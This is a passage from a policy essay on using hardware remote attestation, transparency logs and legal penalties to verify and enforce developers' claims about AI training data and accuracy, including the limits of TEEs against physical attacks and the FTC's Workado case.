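In the lender's case, the developer wants the result to be a high enough count of women. If it owns the machine, it can choose the processor model, delay updates, and work on the hardware undisturbed for months. It can even ruin a few processors while trying to extract the attestation key. The processor therefore has to protect that key from its owner.

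Neither Laminator nor PAL\*M guarantees that attestations remain trustworthy when the developer runs the machine. Laminator points out that leaks of training data are not a concern in its setting, since attestation adds no sensitive data to the trusted execution environment. It acknowledges that a leaked attestation key would undermine the attestations, but leaves it to the platform's maker to prevent that. PAL\*M excludes physical attacks, so its formal check of the protocol doesn't cover a developer who physically tampers with the server.

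In 2025, researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD hardware forged valid attestations. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that their work also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

Both processor makers replied that they had never promised protection against such physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the research does not change its position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD (2025) announced that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" for the same reason. Intel lists no TCB recovery for this research, so a machine vulnerable to these attacks can still count as up to date.

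Intel and AMD don't seem to have widened their guarantees in 2026. Intel's April revision of its paper on memory protection (Intel, 2026) still lists only partial protection of secrecy against physical attacks. Protection against altered memory is partial in the stronger of two modes and absent in the other, and neither mode stops an attacker from restoring old memory contents. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another problem that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes for it anyway, starting in December 2025. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported a new hardware attack that breaks both companies' memory protection.

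In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is debatable for cloud customers, because a reputable cloud company can guard its buildings, but Schneier is right about a developer attesting its own compliance on its own server. Buyers may not realise how limited the guarantee is. RAND's guide to the subject repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the enclave makers' statements contradict.

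### What could make up for the developer's access

The simplest remedy is for the developer to rent the machine from an independent cloud company. The developer could then forge an attestation only by exploiting a software flaw or getting help from someone at that company. The lender has to trust the cloud company to guard its machines and install updates, but the company has no stake in the number of women. Some cloud companies also develop AI models, though, and they would not be independent hosts for those models.

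The lender also needs evidence that the machine is in the cloud company's building. The company could provide this by confirming that the certificate in the quote belongs to one of its machines. Alternatively, servers at known locations could measure how quickly the chip responds to them. A response within a millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. That could confirm which region the chip is in, but it could not distinguish the data centre from the developer's office across town. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

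Attestations from several chip makers help against some failures. Suppose a verifier puts the chance that Intel's attestation is compromised at one in 20, and the same for AMD's. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are compromised is one in 400. Independence is a reasonable assumption for firmware flaws or a dishonest chip maker, but not if the developer owns both machines, because it could use physical access to compromise both. A PAL\*M quote involves both Intel and NVIDIA, but it counts as only one attestation because both have to be sound.

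The developer can easily repeat a count on a second make of hardware, but not a training run.

Inspectors could check the machine itself, or seal it before the training run and examine the seals afterwards. This would suit a small developer with one server, but it would take a lot of work in a data centre, and inspectors can't watch every machine all the time. Researchers have also proposed tamper-proof enclosures that contain a separate processor to monitor the AI chip. If opened, the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

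A zero-knowledge proof is the best backup for the count of women, and Laminator's verifier could accept one alongside the attestations. The practical backup for neural network training is an auditor who recomputes parts of the run.

### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based ways of governing AI by how close they are to use. The ratings rest on published literature and Ansari's own judgement, without a formal survey of experts. Those most relevant to premise 1 are:

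| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Locating chips by response time | Near-term, in software |
| TEE attestation of AI workloads, secure enough for governance | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training from partly recomputed transcripts | Requires research and development |
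| Tamper-proof enclosures with a monitoring processor | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that start only if several parties approve cryptographically | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering, whereas "requires research and development" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The second description is too harsh for TEE attestation, since PAL\*M has a working prototype. Blackwell machines can also now train on eight confidential GPUs together, so one of Ansari's reasons, that such GPUs can't yet work together, is out of date. But physical access is still a problem, and it is enough to justify the low rating where the developer owns the machine. The designers of the tamper-proof enclosure expect that high physical security "could take several years".

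Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. Breaking it should cost companies and other non-state groups more than complying, while an attack by a state should at least leave traces that inspectors can find, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. Ansari adds that even a state could hardly open and probe thousands of chips.

This is less reassuring for attestation than for limits on computing power, because the developer needs the key from only one processor to forge the count of women. For a training run on 10,000 GPUs, a verifier could demand a separate attestation from every registered machine, which would make forgery take much more work.

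### Which verifiers can rely on which arrangement

A buyer such as the lender can reasonably rely on attestations from an independent cloud company if the company confirms the machine is its own and the lender's software uses the newest verification data. If the developer used its own server, the signed count still protects the lender against careless mistakes and later edits to the figures, but not against a developer willing to break into its own hardware. For an important purchase, the lender should insist on independent hosting or a zero-knowledge proof of the count.

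A national regulator can make more use of attestations from developer-owned machines because it can combine them with its legal powers. An EU market surveillance authority, for instance, could accept attested figures from most developers and demand the data from a few chosen at random. Ansari considers TEE attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation, but the paper's description of the tools for this purpose as deployable or near-term contradicts its own rating of TEE attestation. When a developer has a lot to gain from cheating, a regulator should not treat an attestation from the developer's own server as sufficient.

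A rival state has the least reason to trust current hardware. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so China, for example, would have to consider whether the US government could obtain signing keys or have a back door built into the chips. Ansari considers tampering during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Hosting in an American cloud or adding a second American chip would not help with this problem.

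Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for both sides to check training transcripts on a neutral group of computers that they both trust. The protocols for this still need research, as do the tamper-proof enclosures. For now, a rival state would have to rely mainly on inspections that both sides have agreed to.

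## Holding a developer to an attested claim

Inspections and attestations can both show a verifier what a developer did, but a developer is accountable for a claim only when an identifiable party has to answer for it to a body that can impose consequences. If the count of 8,000 women turns out to be wrong, the lender has to show who made the claim, exactly what they claimed, and that it was false. A court or an authority then has to be able to act.

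### Who answers for the count

The hardware's signature on the count identifies a processor, and Intel's certificates tie the key to a machine but not to a company. A rented machine belongs to the cloud provider anyway. If the count proved false, the developer could say that a contractor had run the measurer on a trial version of the data, or that a reseller had attached the quote to the wrong product.

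The developer therefore has to sign as well. It can put its claim in a sentence, such as "we trained *M* on 24,000 records, 8,000 of them from women", and use its own secret key *sk*ᴰ to compute

Sign(*sk*ᴰ; claim, *h(M)*, *h*(quote), officer's name, date).

With this signature, the company also answers for what the hardware can't vouch for, namely that the 8,000 records marked "female" really describe women.

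An outside body has to confirm that the attestation key belongs to the company. In the EU, supervised providers check a company's identity and issue it a "qualified electronic seal". Under the eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that data with such a seal is intact and comes from that company, but this presumption does not extend to data signed only with an attestation key.

Naming an officer gives that person a reason to ask questions before the claim is published. This only works if the officer has to sign the claim personally. If a company's build system signs model cards automatically, the company could publish them without anyone reading them.

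### Preserving the claim in a public log

A developer can easily change the model card on its website. If the lender goes to court in 2028, it needs the card from 2026, and a transparency log can show that its copy of the card has not changed since then.

Suppose a log has four entries, *e*₁ to *e*₄, each an attestation or a signed card. The operator hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

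root = *h*(*h*(*h*(*e*₁), *h*(*e*₂)), *h*(*h*(*e*₃), *h*(*e*₄))).

The operator signs the root and publishes it with a timestamp. To prove that *e*₂ is in the log, the operator gives the lender *h*(*e*₁) and the combined hash of *e*₃ and *e*₄, from which the lender can recompute the root. With a million entries, the proof takes 20 hashes. If anyone alters or deletes *e*₂ later, the log no longer produces the root that the lender saved. A similar proof shows that a longer version of the log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order.

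The developer also cannot add a backdated claim to a log root that outsiders saved two years ago. It can log a corrected card, but the old one stays visible beside it.

However, a dishonest operator could maintain two logs and show one to the lender and the other to a regulator. The lender and the regulator would notice only if they compared roots. Browser makers and website owners face the same problem with the public logs of website certificates, and independent monitors watch those logs for them. If the developer runs its own log and nobody else saves the roots, the log offers little more assurance than the website did.

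A log that holds only hashes also can't replace the files. Once the developer deletes *D*, nobody can find out whether the 8,000 records were mislabelled. The lender's contract should require the developer to keep the data for a set period, as far as privacy law allows.

A log can protect an honest company too. In an example from Schnabl and colleagues, the operator of a self-driving car could use the log after an accident to prove in court that the model driving the car at the time had passed its audit. If the model had not passed, the injured person could use the same log to show that.

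### When the model card and the signed value disagree

Suppose the developer attested an accuracy of 81% in March 2026, and a year later its model card gives 84%. The lender would go through these steps:

1. It checks that the card and the attestation contain the same *h(M)*, so the developer can't reply that the card describes a newer model.
2. It checks that both contain the same *h(E)* and name the same metric, which rules out a different test.
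3. It finds the attestation in the log with its date, so the developer must have had the lower figure when it published the card.
4. It checks the company's signature on both documents.

The two figures can't both be right, so the developer has to explain which one is wrong. This works only if the card contains the hashes, because no figure can contradict a claim of "industry-leading accuracy" for an unnamed version.

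The lender also needs to trust the hardware less here than it did for a finding of compliance, because a developer that had broken into its own processor would have forged a better number than the one on its card. An attestation unfavorable to the developer is therefore fairly credible even if it comes from the developer's own server.

A dishonest developer that is careful will make sure its card and its attestations agree, so the contradicting evidence has to come from another source, such as an employee who gives the authorities a copy of the training file and the original labels. Without an attestation, the developer could dismiss the file as an early draft. If the file's hash equals the *h(D)* in the proof of training, the developer can't make that claim, and the labels show that 3,000 of the "women" were men. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying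 bounties to whistleblowers who reveal such omissions and deceptions.

### Penalties for false statements

The main rules differ in which statements they cover:

| Rule | False statement | Maximum penalty | Who can impose or seek it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99(5) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a notified body (an official certifier) | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for small companies, whichever is lower | National authorities |
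| AI Act, Article 101 | The same, from the provider of a general-purpose model in reply to the Commission, if intentional or negligent | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General |
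| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Deceptive or unsubstantiated claims to consumers | Usually an order at first, with fines for breaking it | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could thus pay up to €20 million for misleading a national authority, or €60 million for misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model. But these two provisions cover only answers to official requests, so neither applies if the developer sends the lender a false model card. The lender would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Once the high-risk duties apply, false technical documentation could also break the duty to document, for which Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

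California's penalty is smaller, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies it only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. One violation therefore costs such a company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

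Attestation could matter most for that exemption. A developer that relied on an attested test result has a good argument that its statement was reasonable, even if someone later finds a bug in the measurer. But it will be hard for a developer to plead good faith if its own log contains a result that contradicts the statement. The same evidence would help show whether a provider was negligent under Article 101.

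### An AI detector with 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Workado had actually taken a free model from Hugging Face, which students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

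The students had also tested their model on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. An FTC press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, apparently confusing the two figures. If the 74.5% and 53.2% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model recognised about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 95.8 and 53.2 is 74.5, and so rarely mislabelled human writing as AI-written.

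The 98% was real. The model card by Sivesind and Winje (2023), in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives an accuracy of 98.2% and labels it "in-domain", meaning on the kind of text the model was trained on. The students could have run this test in a TEE and obtained

Sign(*sk*; "AccAtt", *h(M)*, *h(E)*, 98.2%),

where *E* is a set of research abstracts. The first four premises could all have been true, and Workado's advertisement would have been just as misleading, because its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. A "hardware-verified 98%" badge might even have sold more subscriptions.

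Workado's claim about the training data would have been easier to refute. A proof of training, combined with a count of records by source, could have shown that the dataset consisted of abstracts and contained no blog posts. The FTC described this claim in its complaint, but its only charge concerned the accuracy claim.

The case also shows why it matters who signs which claim. The students published a figure and stated its limits, but Workado repeated the figure without them. If liability fell on whoever signed the attestation, it would fall on the students.

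Workado settled without a fine and without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids claims about how well the company's detectors work unless the company has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must submit annual compliance reports, sworn under penalty of perjury, for four years. It must also keep its test data, records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the expected use. Attested hashes could show that the files it kept are the ones it tested on, and a measurer could check for overlap, but a person has to supply the reasons.

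Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The commissioners declined, replying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order was already adequate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had listed a duty to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one of its definitions still refers to it. The order therefore gives customers no right to see the evidence, whether or not it is attested.

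### The software form that an executive had to sign

The US government has tried attestations that rely on a person's signature instead of hardware measurements. After an executive order on cybersecurity, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain attestations from their software suppliers. The cybersecurity agency CISA then wrote a common form on which suppliers declared that they had followed official guidance on secure development, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

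The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the form, which warned that a wilfully false statement could be a federal crime. The government therefore knew whom to hold responsible, but it received little evidence that the statements were true. A TEE's quote would provide stronger evidence for a claim without identifying who is answerable for it.

In January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that each agency may now decide whether to use the form, and predicts that this will create uncertainty for suppliers. OMB complained that the old process had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026) and had neglected insecure hardware. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds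 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden administration official called the withdrawal the Trump administration's "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity.

OMB's complaint could also apply to AI attestations if companies came to treat them as just another form to fill in. But a measurer at least has to run on the actual data, whereas an executive can sign a form after a short conversation with the engineers.

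### Should attestations count as evidence of conformity?

A court can already consider an attestation. In US federal courts, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party submit the output of a computer process without calling a witness to authenticate it, if a qualified person certifies that the process gives accurate results. For the count of women, an expert would have to vouch for the enclave and the measurer, and the other side could still dispute what the number means. Regulators could go further and accept attestations as a normal way to show that a system conforms to the rules, but whether they should is an open question.

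One argument for attestation is that it could supply trustworthy inputs to software that assesses compliance. Marino and Lane, who advocate such software, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for as much as 17% of an AI system's cost.

In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) draws on experience as a federal health regulator, when companies sent test reports as PDFs, some containing screenshots, which made it hard to verify what anyone had done. Morrison now works for EQTY Lab, which sells certificates signed by Intel and NVIDIA hardware and puts their overhead at 10%. Morrison therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, but screenshots can still be faked. Schnabl and colleagues add that attestation keeps both the model and the test confidential, and prevents honest mistakes such as mixing up two audit results or deploying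 the wrong version.

The most serious objection is that an attestation can give false assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses the part it examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. For example, a developer may run a well-controlled flagship model alongside research models and custom versions that nobody has audited. An attestation makes this error easier to make because it is so precise about one file. Jin and colleagues expect users to make a similar mistake by treating a verified guardrail as proof of safety.

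Another objection is that regulators would come to depend on a few chip makers. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone who uses their system has to trust the hardware vendor. If Intel stopped supporting a processor, or refused to fix a physical attack, a regulator could do little except stop accepting that processor's attestations, and developers would need another way to show they comply.

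Small developers might also struggle to implement attestation. Laminator's millisecond overhead is no problem for them, but someone has to set up the protected machine, and Schnabl and colleagues found that many confidential computing platforms have limited documentation and few easy-to-use libraries. A five-person company selling an income classifier may not be able to spare an engineer for this, as a large company can. If regulators required attestation before shared measurers were available, they could push such small companies out of the market for little benefit.

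On balance, regulators should accept an attestation as rebuttable evidence of the number it contains. It should not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings. Under that rule, the developer could cite "8,000 of 24,000" without handing over its data, but would still have to argue that one third is representative. Granting the presumption would resemble a bargain that Brundage and colleagues warn against in US liability law, where a company would get broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit.

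### Four levels of audit assurance

Regulators could also say how much confidence they need before they decide which evidence to accept. Brundage and colleagues, whose paper comes from the auditing institute AVERI and more than two dozen other organisations, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the most advanced developers. The readiness dates are their estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon:

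| Level | Duration and rough cost | Evidence about models and training | What can escape the auditors | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Written statements by the company about its training processes | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; statistical signatures that match the audited model to the one in use | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
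| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Proof of training; cryptographic records of computing use | Compromised monitoring or hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The "attestations about training processes" at AAL-1 are attestations in the legal sense, and auditors take them largely at face value.

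Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, where auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering, inspect buildings without warning and work in several independent teams. These measures would address much of the risk from the developer's physical access to its machines. Without them, a signed count from the developer's own server doesn't give very high assurance and is closer to the evidence at AAL-1 or AAL-2. Auditors could still use it at those levels, and for small models it would cost far less than the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested language model evaluations in protected NVIDIA hardware, though so far only on small systems that are not in production.

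The levels would also give auditors a way to deal with missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If a developer has attested its training data for three models in a row and declines to for the fourth, an auditor should ask why, and should note in the report if the developer doesn't answer.

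So far, no US state requires developers to reach any of these levels. Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points to draft federal bills that would create private "independent verification organizations" to vet models.

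The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others takes a middle position. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules, and says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. The level of detail also determines how much attestation can contribute. If a company promises "rigorous testing" in its framework, no signed result can show that it broke the promise. If it promises to run a named test on every new model and withhold any model that scores above a stated limit, the Attorney General can compare the promise with the log.
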